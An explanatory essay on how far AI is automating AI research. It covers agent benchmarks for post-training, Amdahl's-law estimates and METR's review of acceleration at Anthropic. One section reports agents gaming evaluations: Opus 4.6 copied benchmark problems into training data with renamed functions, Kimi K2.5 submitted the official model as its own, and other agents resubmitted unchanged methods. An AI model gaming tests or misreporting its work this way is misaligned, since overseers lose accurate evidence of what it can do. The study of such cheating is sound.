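At a 2 percent success rate, most of the model's training examples are wrong. A second, independent check with the same error rate would cut the 49 bad examples to two or three. But if the second check is another language model that misses the same mistakes, it might remove hardly any.

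Checking answers against a key can also let bad examples through. On a multiple-choice test with five options, about a fifth of random guesses are right, and STaR would keep the reasoning that came before them. A lucky guess is much less likely when the model must calculate the answer without being given options.

### When models learn from models

The usual objection to training on a model's text is that errors should accumulate from one model to the next. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues tested an extreme case in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a new dataset, trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process. Later models predicted real text worse, and the rarer parts of the original data disappeared first. The researchers called this model collapse.

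Chance alone can cause some of the loss. Suppose one text in 1,000 mentions a certain rare disease, and the model reproduces that rate perfectly. If it generates 1,000 texts, the chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. If none does, the next model can't learn about the disease from its training data, and neither can its successors.

The simplest remedy is to keep the human text. When Shumailov and colleagues retained a tenth of the original data in each generation, performance declined only slightly. Laboratories have no reason to delete their human text, so the version of the experiment that discarded all of it is not a realistic forecast. The web is a more plausible source of trouble because it now contains a lot of unlabelled model output.

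Outside checks also help, because they add information that the model didn't have, as the tests did for Codex. But they can't supply what the model never writes, and they may narrow the data further. For example, a model might solve an easy problem in 900 of 1,000 attempts and a hard one in 20 of 1,000. Even if the checks made no mistakes, 98 percent of the resulting training set would be solutions to the easy problem, unless developers limited how many of those they kept.

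### Agents that do the training

Besides writing examples, post-training involves deciding which examples the model needs, running the training and finding out why it went wrong. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents this whole job on a small scale. An agent receives one of four pretrained models, with between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and one of seven tests to improve on. It has web access and ten hours on one H100 chip, but no training data or starter code, and it may not train on the test questions.

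The overall score weights each test by 1 / (official − base), where "base" is the untrained model's score and "official" is the score of its developers' own post-trained version. Competition mathematics therefore counts about three times as much as function calling (writing correctly formatted commands for other software). The table includes later results from *TrainExplorer* (2026), which describes a system of several agents running on the openly available model GLM-5.2. All scores are percentages, averaged over the four starting models.

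| Test | Before training | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | TrainExplorer | Official versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 1.5 | 75.9 | 94.4 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| School mathematics | 20.4 | 41.0 | 69.5 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 24.7 | 64.0 | 59.0 | 71.5 |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 18.8 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 43.3 |
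| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.8 | 26.4 | 34.7 | 70.2 |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 11.4 | 29.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 23.2 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 51.1 |

Opus 4.6, the best agent in March 2026, closed 36 percent of the gap between the untrained and official models. GPT-5.6 Sol closed 66 percent and TrainExplorer 72 percent.

Much of the early gain came from teaching the models to answer in the right format. Before training, they scored well below the 25 percent expected from random guessing on the science questions, because they often didn't give an answer the grading program could recognise. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt raised their overall score from 7.5 to 18.1 without any training. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30 fairly easily by this route and to find further progress harder.

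Function calling is also largely a matter of format, and the models that agents trained beat the official versions at it. The comparison favors the agents, because each trained a model for a single test, while the official versions have to perform well on many tasks. More surprisingly, the agents' models scored at most half as high as the official versions on creative writing, even though the agents write fluently and could produce any number of sample stories. Evidently, an agent can write well without knowing how to train a small model to do so in ten hours.

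The agents also tended to stick to familiar methods. In the March tests, every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. Only Claude agents used reinforcement learning, always as a second stage and with simple correctness checks as the reward. TrainExplorer addresses this by having a planning agent choose candidate methods from a library of more than 300 papers, and by changing one component at a time. It switched strategy 37.5 percent of the time, compared with 9.5 percent for Claude Code with the same language model, and scored 7.3 points higher.

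### Putting training know-how into text

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoTrainess* that strong agents made mistakes an experienced engineer would avoid, such as formatting conversations incorrectly in the training data. The researchers turned people's methods into rules and ready-made tools for data, training, evaluation, and planning with a log. For instance, before training on a dataset, the agent must check that the examples match the test's format, and remove duplicates and leaked test questions. If the dataset fails, the agent must rebuild it or choose different sources.

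With these instructions, an agent running on GPT-5.4 scored 26.9 on PostTrainBench, up from 23.2 with only a command line. On one of the four starting models, the researchers removed one set of tools at a time. The score fell by 3.5 points without the data tools, 8.5 without planning and the log, 8.6 without the evaluation tools and 12.4 without the training tools. At least some of the practical knowledge that an engineer has and a well-read newcomer lacks can therefore be written down in a text file. But people wrote that file, and the agent still scored far below the official models.

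*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) turned records of this work into training data. An automatic process searched conference papers and an evaluation platform for datasets and built 281 tasks, in each of which an agent tries to improve a model on one dataset. Frontier models attempted the tasks with the AutoTrainess tools and extra advice. The researchers discarded sessions that contained cheating or common mistakes, or that failed to improve the model, and split the remaining 324 into 1,240 training examples. Training on these raised a 35-billion-parameter model's PostTrainBench score from 13.1 to 30.0, slightly above GPT-5.5's 27.8 in the same setup.

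A log of one model training another can thus teach a third model to do the same job, which a record of Go games cannot do. The final filter checked whether the trained model had improved, regardless of how sensible the log sounded. The sessions came from stronger models, so this was still distillation. A self-improvement loop would need models that surpass their teachers.

In one of the six tasks in *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), an agent has 12 hours on four chips to train a coding model by reinforcement learning. The rules forbid distillation and supervised fine-tuning, so the agent can't train the model to copy a teacher model. The agent must build most of the training system itself without internet access, and the rewards come from automatic checks on 655 programming tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat the human-built system on this task and the other five,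 which include pretraining a model from scratch. The other ten agents averaged less than half its overall score.

The human-built systems in that comparison had the same chips and usually the same time limit, whereas the official models in PostTrainBench had far more chips and time. Some of the remaining gap in PostTrainBench may therefore reflect compute rather than skill. But people designed the systems in Zhou and colleagues' study for general use, and a team that tuned them for these tasks might have done better.

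### Who checks the training data

An agent that writes training data can include benchmark questions in it. Rank and colleagues flagged Opus 4.6 for this in 12 of 84 runs. In one case it copied programming problems from the benchmark and added "_custom" to the function names, leaving the logic and tests unchanged. Another agent, Kimi K2.5, failed to train its model and submitted the official version instead. The scores in the table count such runs as no improvement, but in a laboratory, a model trained on its own benchmark would seem to have improved until people used it.

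The study of ten kinds of bad behaviour described earlier had stricter rules. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a version of that study, reports that a monitor read each method's code before training and rejected any method that used benchmark data or a stronger model's output. A later review still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance.

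Because the agents couldn't copy a stronger model, 74 percent of their methods used text that the target model had generated itself. Of the methods for reducing flattery, 98 percent trained the model on its own unflattering answers. This makes sense if the model already gives the right answer when nobody has expressed an opinion. It then only has to learn to give the same answer to a user who disagrees, and its own fluent text is enough to teach that. But for a competition problem that the model has never solved, a correct example has to come from a person, a stronger model or a lucky attempt that an outside check confirms. Even for flattery, the agents needed benchmarks to find out which of their methods worked.

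Chen and colleagues also tried this on a much larger model. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested over 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best had only about 2,400 examples, drawn from simple templates and public data. After training on it, the model scored 65 percent on an audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. However, Sonnet 5 had selected the dataset using the same kind of audit, so part of the 65 percent may come from a good fit to the auditor, and the result provides little evidence about behaviour that the audit doesn't cover.

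## How much faster a whole laboratory becomes

By 2026, AI could do part of the work at every stage of the researcher's project. We can't infer from this how much sooner her laboratory will have its next model, because AI doesn't speed up everything a project needs.

Suppose a project used to take a researcher ten working days. She spent five days reading, writing code and fixing it, three waiting for experiments to run, one waiting for a colleague to review her code, and one deciding what the results meant. If AI makes the reading and coding 12 times faster, those five days shrink to less than half a day, while the rest of the work still takes five. The project now takes about 5.4 days, which makes it 1.8 times faster.

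Computer designers know this as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. If a share s of the original time becomes k times faster and the rest stays the same, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

However large k gets, the speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − s), which is 2 when s is one half.

We can also use the formula to estimate s from k and the overall speed-up. In METR's 2026 study of Anthropic, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, while the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before. With k = 12 and a speed-up of 1.9, s is 52 percent. On these numbers, AI has accelerated only about half of what sets the laboratory's pace, and even an infinite k would raise the speed-up only to 2.1.

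This is an illustration, not a measurement. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers the 12x figure very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's gain isn't the same as the company's. But the result depends less on that figure than one might expect. The table gives s for other values of it, including the 1.3 and 3 that METR said would not surprise it.

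| Speed-up of the whole laboratory | Staff 3 times faster | Staff 6 times faster | Staff 12 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 35% | 28% | 25% |
| 1.9 | 71% | 57% | 52% |
| 3.0 | 100% | 80% | 73% |

If staff had overestimated their gain by a factor of two, the middle row would change only from 52 to 57 percent. Uncertainty about the laboratory's speed matters much more.

The remaining share includes the review and judgement described in earlier sections, as well as time on the chips. A three-week training run takes three weeks however quickly somebody wrote the code. People adapt by starting a second project while the first one runs. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) recounts that one Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them. Amdahl's formula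 doesn't account for this, because it treats the work as a single queue. But once everyone has three projects going, they compete for the same chips.

### Can more thinking replace compute?

The laboratory in the earlier example had forty people who proposed 200 experiments a month for a cluster that could run sixty. If AI lets them work out 2,400 proposals a month, the cluster can still run only sixty. The laboratory benefits somewhat, because it can be much choosier about which sixty to run.

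How much it is worth depends on research taste. Assume that the true values of the proposals follow a bell curve and that the laboratory always picks the best. When it runs 60 of 200, the average chosen experiment lies 1.16 standard deviations above the mean proposal. When it runs 60 of 2,400, the figure is 2.34, so the same chips yield about twice the advantage. If the laboratory's predictions have a correlation of only 0.5 with the true values, both figures halve. If it chooses at random, both are zero and the extra proposals are useless. (All this assumes that the 2,400th idea is as good as the first few hundred, which is generous.)

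Labour can save compute in other ways. Faster code lets each chip run more experiments, and an attentive researcher stops a failing run early. In TasteVal, the test of experiment design described earlier, the best model matched the experts' score with less than half the GPU-hours they used.

Economists describe the trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ percent more labour relative to compute. One common formula for the resulting output, here with equal weight on both inputs, is

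output = (½ × C^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

C is the compute for research and L is the labour, each relative to its present amount. With C fixed at 1, the effect of extra labour varies enormously:

| Elasticity σ | Output with 12 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 1.85 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.5 | No limit |
| 2.6 | 5.4 | No limit |

The second row is Amdahl's law again, with half of the work accelerated.

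In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from the spending of four AI companies between 2014 and 2024, and got two incompatible answers. Their baseline estimate was about 2.6, which would make labour and compute good substitutes. When they accounted for the growth of frontier models, which reduces the number of full-size experiments a given amount of compute can run, the estimate was about zero. That would make extra labour nearly useless without extra chips.

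The disagreement is about whether small experiments can substitute for large ones. A clever researcher can learn a lot on a few chips if findings from a model with 100 million parameters also hold for frontier models. Otherwise, the large run is still necessary. The answer probably differs between kinds of research, and data from four companies can't narrow it down much.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

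Another approach is to set theory aside and measure how fast a laboratory's models improve. The most detailed attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. METR's staff had access to Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

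Companies normally keep most of the data internal. The newsletter thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), quotes METR's list, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of algorithmic efficiency, training compute by area, headcount, surveys by team, and the amount spent on running agents. METR worked from these records and from interviews with about 15 key staff. According to Brinsa, it neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

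METR's main conclusion is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project held this view.

The public part of the evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast the AECI rose before and after October 2025 and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani quote METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

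That interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumption about how task difficulty varies. When METR changed its assumptions, the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The result is weaker than the headline suggests, since a reasonable reading of the same scores could give 1.1, although METR also based its judgement on other evidence.

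Anthropic gave a figure of 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR got a higher figure, mainly by adding newer, unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, known only as Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October. METR dated each model by when most employees could start using it. With only the public models, the acceleration could have been a single jump in early 2026 followed by progress at the old rate. Adding the unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely.

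When METR fitted the trend to models from all developers instead of Anthropic's alone, the acceleration fell to 1.4. METR says Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make the later rise look steeper, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Naam's view is closer to the first explanation. He argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. A company that starts behind can improve quickly for a while by adopting what others have already worked out, with or without AI.

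### How much of it AI caused

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute was already growing before October 2025, so it could explain a faster trend only if its growth had sped up. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It calls this estimate subjective, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the matter.

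The rate rose from 1 to 1.9, and AI's 80 percent share of that 0.9 increase is 0.72. Without AI the rate would have been roughly 1.18, so AI multiplied it by 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6. Using 1.6 instead of 1.9 in Amdahl's formula lowers the accelerated share from 52 to about 41 percent.

One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the acceleration. METR itself thinks that factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration, and they leave AI's share open. This conflicts with METR less than it first appears to, because METR ruled out only training compute, and a company can also spend more on experiments, data and people. Still, if those inputs explain most of the rise, AI can't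 explain 80 percent of it.

The staff surveys don't settle this. The 12x figure comes from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji. A few months earlier, they had given about half that figure for Claude Mythos 5. If 52 percent of the work could be accelerated in both periods, a real rise from 6x to 12x on that work would have made the laboratory only 8 percent faster.

People are also bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* reports that the developers whom AI slowed down in METR's 2025 trial thought it had made them about 20 percent more productive. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report. METR thought the results provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. It recommended a larger sample, finer answer options and other indicators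 that would reveal a change earlier.

Lines of code are no better, as Anthropic concedes about its own eightfold rise.

In interviews, staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". This fits the earlier sections, in which models did very well when someone else had defined the problem.

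### What readers can't check

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed a lot. METR submitted about 100 pages and says Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR writes that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

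Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said in a statement that the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

His argument is reasonable for a description of which technique produced which gain, but it works less well for a summary figure. Outsiders would learn a lot from the average time between an idea and a result, while competitors would learn little.

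METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together, so the missing pages may not prove the case. The review was also limited because, according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

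Outside access did change one part of the public picture. Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic was less certain and called it plausible that the speed-up was more than twofold. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as concluding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

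The factor of two matters because Anthropic has tied a safety threshold to it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has crossed it. If the threshold counts only the speed-up caused by AI, the rough calculation above puts the company at 1.6, below the threshold, but the uncertainty easily extends past 2.

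### The laboratories' own measures

Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings.

Amdahl's law helps to compare this with METR's result. If Claude did that 26 percent instantly and nothing else changed, the laboratory would become 1/0.74, or 1.35, times faster. The work Claude leads therefore can't account for a doubling by itself, and any further gain from AI must come from help with work that people still lead. That agrees with what staff told METR. (A year earlier, as Shibu (2025), in *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*, reported, the company's engineers said they could fully delegate up to 20 percent of their tasks. The two percentages measure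 different things, so they don't form a trend.)

Extrapolating from Anthropic's data, Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. His projection assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to hand over to Claude than those already handed over, and the tests of open-ended research give good reason to doubt that assumption.

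OpenAI describes its progress by comparing its models to human research staff. In September 2026 it announced an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the system and set its priorities. They had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed. In the system card for a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI rates the model "High" for self-improvement. Under the 2025 version of the company's safety framework, that level means that, compared with 2024, the model helps every researcher about as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would.

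The next level up in that framework, "Critical", is easier to relate to a whole laboratory. One way to reach it is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. By Amdahl's law, a fivefold speed-up requires AI to accelerate at least 80 percent of the work that sets the laboratory's pace. If AI makes that work 12 times faster, the required share is 87 percent. An AI intern that needs help half the time is far from meeting this requirement, even if every researcher has a hundred of them.

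### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI

Naam's doubts about benchmarks also apply to the capability index. On real tasks inside companies, he finds an 80 percent time horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward from the company's own to account for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. An estimate based on the capability index would be about nine hours, 33 times his 16-minute figure for OpenAI.

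A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If horizons double every four months, real work lags benchmarks by about 20 months, which hardly refutes the forecasts. Naam anticipates this reply and says that the 80 percent horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted, so the lag is getting longer. Four months of data from one company is weak evidence for a long-run trend, but it is data about real work, and the forecasts rest on little such data.

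His figures are compatible with METR's, though, because the two measure different things. A horizon is the length of job that AI can take over with fair reliability. An assistant that can be trusted for only 16 minutes at a time can't run a project, but it can still speed up a researcher whose day consists mostly of small jobs, such as finding the cause of an error, plotting a result or changing a configuration file. METR also acknowledges that the AECI covers tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and that it doesn't know how far the acceleration extends to messier ones.

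Naam and METR agree about the redactions. OpenAI has published month-by-month success rates on its own tasks, and Naam thinks Anthropic should do the same, especially since the company says AI will soon double its pace.

### One doubling or several

If a laboratory becomes twice as fast and stays at that speed, its next few models will arrive sooner, but it won't have a self-improvement loop. Such a loop requires each model to make the next one arrive faster still.

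Whether that happens depends on two quantities. Suppose each new generation of models multiplies the speed of research by a, and each improvement requires d times as much work as the last because the easier ideas have gone. Each generation then takes d/a times as long as the one before. If a is 1.2, d is 1.1 and one generation takes six months, the next takes 5.5 months and the one after that about five. If a is only 1.04 and d is still 1.1, the next generation takes more than six months, and progress slows down even though every model is better than the last.

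The second case is what Amdahl's law predicts if AI keeps getting better at the same half of the work. When s is 52 percent, making staff 24 times faster instead of 12 raises the laboratory's speed by just 4 percent. Extending the 12-fold gain to 70 percent of the work would raise the laboratory's speed from 1.9 to 2.8 times its original level. The loop therefore depends far more on AI taking over new stages of a project than on AI getting faster at coding.

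METR did not expect this result, and neither did Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to thezvi. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, and it sees a significant risk of faster acceleration. It also says that its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information, and that it isn't confident in its current view. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that view.

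A laboratory could make this much easier to judge, without revealing any technique, by reporting how long a typical project spends at each stage, including days spent waiting for chips or a reviewer, and repeating the count after each new model. If waiting takes up a growing share of a project, the speed-up is approaching its limit. If the time people spend deciding what to do next also starts to shrink, without the results getting worse, then AI is speeding up a part of the work that currently limits the overall gain under Amdahl's law.

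## Whether skill with language is enough for research

Most of the doubts so far, such as Collins's about tacit knowledge and Wolf's about asking new questions, concerned one part of a project. Other sceptics argue more generally that a system built on text lacks something research needs, though they disagree about whether that is thought, a model of the world, the ability to learn, or most of the skills in a researcher's job. Their arguments also help in choosing between the three meanings of "close" in the opening section: that language skill is enough for research, that it is a starting point for further training, or that it mattered little compared with automatic checking.

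### Language and thought in people

*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews evidence that language and thought are separate in the human brain, though people tend to assume that someone who talks well about a subject can also think well about it. The paper describes a double dissociation, in which some people lose language but can still think, while others keep their language but have impaired thinking. Severe aphasia, often the result of a stroke, can leave a person barely able to produce or follow sentences. *Large Language Models* (2023) notes that some people with aphasia can still solve logic puzzles, compose music and work out what somebody else believes. Brain scans also support the separation. Fedorenko told MIT News that the brain's language mechanisms are "not really engaged" in thinking, and the scans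 of programmers described earlier gave a similar result for code.

The aphasia cases are the more striking half of this evidence, but they matter less for AI. They show that thought can exist without language, while the question about language models is whether language can exist without thought. Some people speak fluently but reason badly, and they are a better comparison.

Fluency doesn't guarantee reasoning, but a system may still be able to learn to reason from text. A network trained to predict text may divide up its work differently from a brain, and a lot of text records the results of somebody's thinking. Suppose a training document lists the prices of six items and then their total. A model that has learned only what totals usually look like will predict a plausible number, while a model that can add will predict the correct one. Pretraining therefore rewards learning to add, which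 isn't a language skill.

In *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, Watumull rejects Fedorenko and colleagues' account and argues that language creates thoughts rather than expressing them. If he is right, the case for language models is easier to make. But he argues from aesthetics and linguistic theory, and neither explains how people with aphasia solve puzzles.

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald et al., 2023) applied the distinction to AI. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, and functional competence is the ability to understand and use language in the world. A model needs formal competence to write "the runs were" instead of "the runs was", and functional competence to tell whether the runs support the claim in a paper's abstract. The paper found that language models were surprisingly good at formal competence, but that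 their functional competence was "spotty" and often required specialised further training or external modules.

Laboratories have since done both of those things, with reinforcement learning as the further training and a command line as the external module. The paper is therefore more an early version of the view that language skill is a starting point than an objection to the language argument. It is still unclear whether the two kinds of competence are separate inside the models. If they are not, developers might need new architectures or training procedures, according to *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025). The answer matters for explaining how models work, but not for judging whether an agent has fixed a bug.

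### Predicting what an action will do

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and now runs AMI Labs, which is building an alternative to language models. In April 2026, he told an audience at Brown that the industry was counting on language models to reach human-level intelligence, and called this "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026). He said much the same in Paris in September, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026).

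In his view, an intelligent system needs a world model. LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, give the definition: a world model takes the state of the world at one moment and a possible action, and predicts the next state. A system that has one can plan, because it can choose a goal and search for actions that would lead there. He says language models are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions, in an interview with Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*. (AMI Labs is in the portfolio of Gamble's investment firm, so both of them have a stake in the answer.)

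LeCun also argues that language came first because text is easier to predict than video. He spent more than ten years trying to get systems to predict video, and was surprised that simple prediction worked so well for text. A model can give a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is finite, but nobody knows how to do this for every possible next frame of a video. If you let go of a pen balanced on your hand, you can predict that it will fall, but not in which direction. His alternative, called JEPA, makes its predictions in an abstract representation that leaves out such unpredictable details.

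He supports his case with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the two optic nerves have about two million fibres, each carrying roughly one byte per second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

This is about as much data as the text used to pretrain a large language model, which would take a person about 400,000 years to read. But the calculation counts bytes, and most of what the eye sends is nearly the same as what it sent a moment before. And children blind from birth learn to reason without any visual data.

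LeCun's argument is much stronger for robots and factories than for AI research, and he partly concedes this. He believes in language models for coding and mathematics, where "the mere manipulation of symbols is actually kind of the substrate of reasoning". In these fields a system can also run a program or check a proof, so an agent that can't predict what a code edit will do can make the edit and see the result.

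Researchers can't quickly check a result when the experiment is a training run that takes three weeks. Nor can anyone derive the behaviour of a half-trained network from its code, which makes it more like a natural phenomenon than a proof. LeCun's exception may therefore not cover all of AI research. But in the study of research world models described earlier, Claude Opus 5 did much better than chance at predicting experimental results. It therefore has some ability to predict them, although its rankings were far from perfect and the pretraining experiments used small models.

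### Learning a game without instructions

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in 2019 that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can make a system skilled by giving it enough training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills. On this view, a language model could do well on familiar research tasks by recalling similar ones but fail when a project posed a new kind of problem.

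ARC-AGI-3, the latest in a series of tests based on this idea, consists of turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for two test set-ups, or harnesses, on games that aren't public:

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
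|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness and the Provider Adapter differ mainly in memory. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long histories. Astra did better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort.

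The choice of harness also distorted comparisons between models. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 percent, which is still a large gain over Sol. Sol had also been held back by its memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol solved all six levels of one game with similar settings, while no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level.

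ARC Prize, which runs the test, uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. The Adapter harness is more relevant to whether AI can do research, because no laboratory would deliberately erase an agent's reasoning halfway through a project.

Chollet's definition concerns efficiency, and ARC Prize measured that as well. It tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level. With the Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could solve the games. However, the count starts with the first move, so it excludes the enormous amount of text and practice used to train Astra. People might still be far more efficient by a measure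 that included training.

The way Astra played also matters for LeCun's argument. It invented a shorthand for the rules of each game, with entries such as "retract10 to2" for a planned change to one of the mechanisms. In another set-up, where it could also write code, it faced a maze with guards and moving patrols. It wrote one program to find routes and others to model combat and the patrols, then another to compare its predictions with what happened. Astra had built a world model out of symbols, by LeCun's own definition, although he would expect a model of its kind not to have one.

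The games are small, though, and ARC Prize points out that they have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. In research, a single step may take a week on the cluster, and there is no automatic signal that the problem is solved.

Mathematics tests novelty outside games. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he had used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Eisenstadt and Metz quote him in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He published the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. People still have to confirm that the code states the right problem and hides no assumptions, as International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician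 Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains. Two independent groups said the next day that they had "full confidence" in the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, but mathematicians have not yet formally accepted the result.

If the proof is right, Claude can't have recalled it, because nobody had written it down. This would be strong evidence against the view that language models only retrieve what they have read, but only weak evidence that they can choose research questions, since Alpöge had wanted to solve this problem since college. He also steered the work towards a promising approach, and Lean checked the steps.

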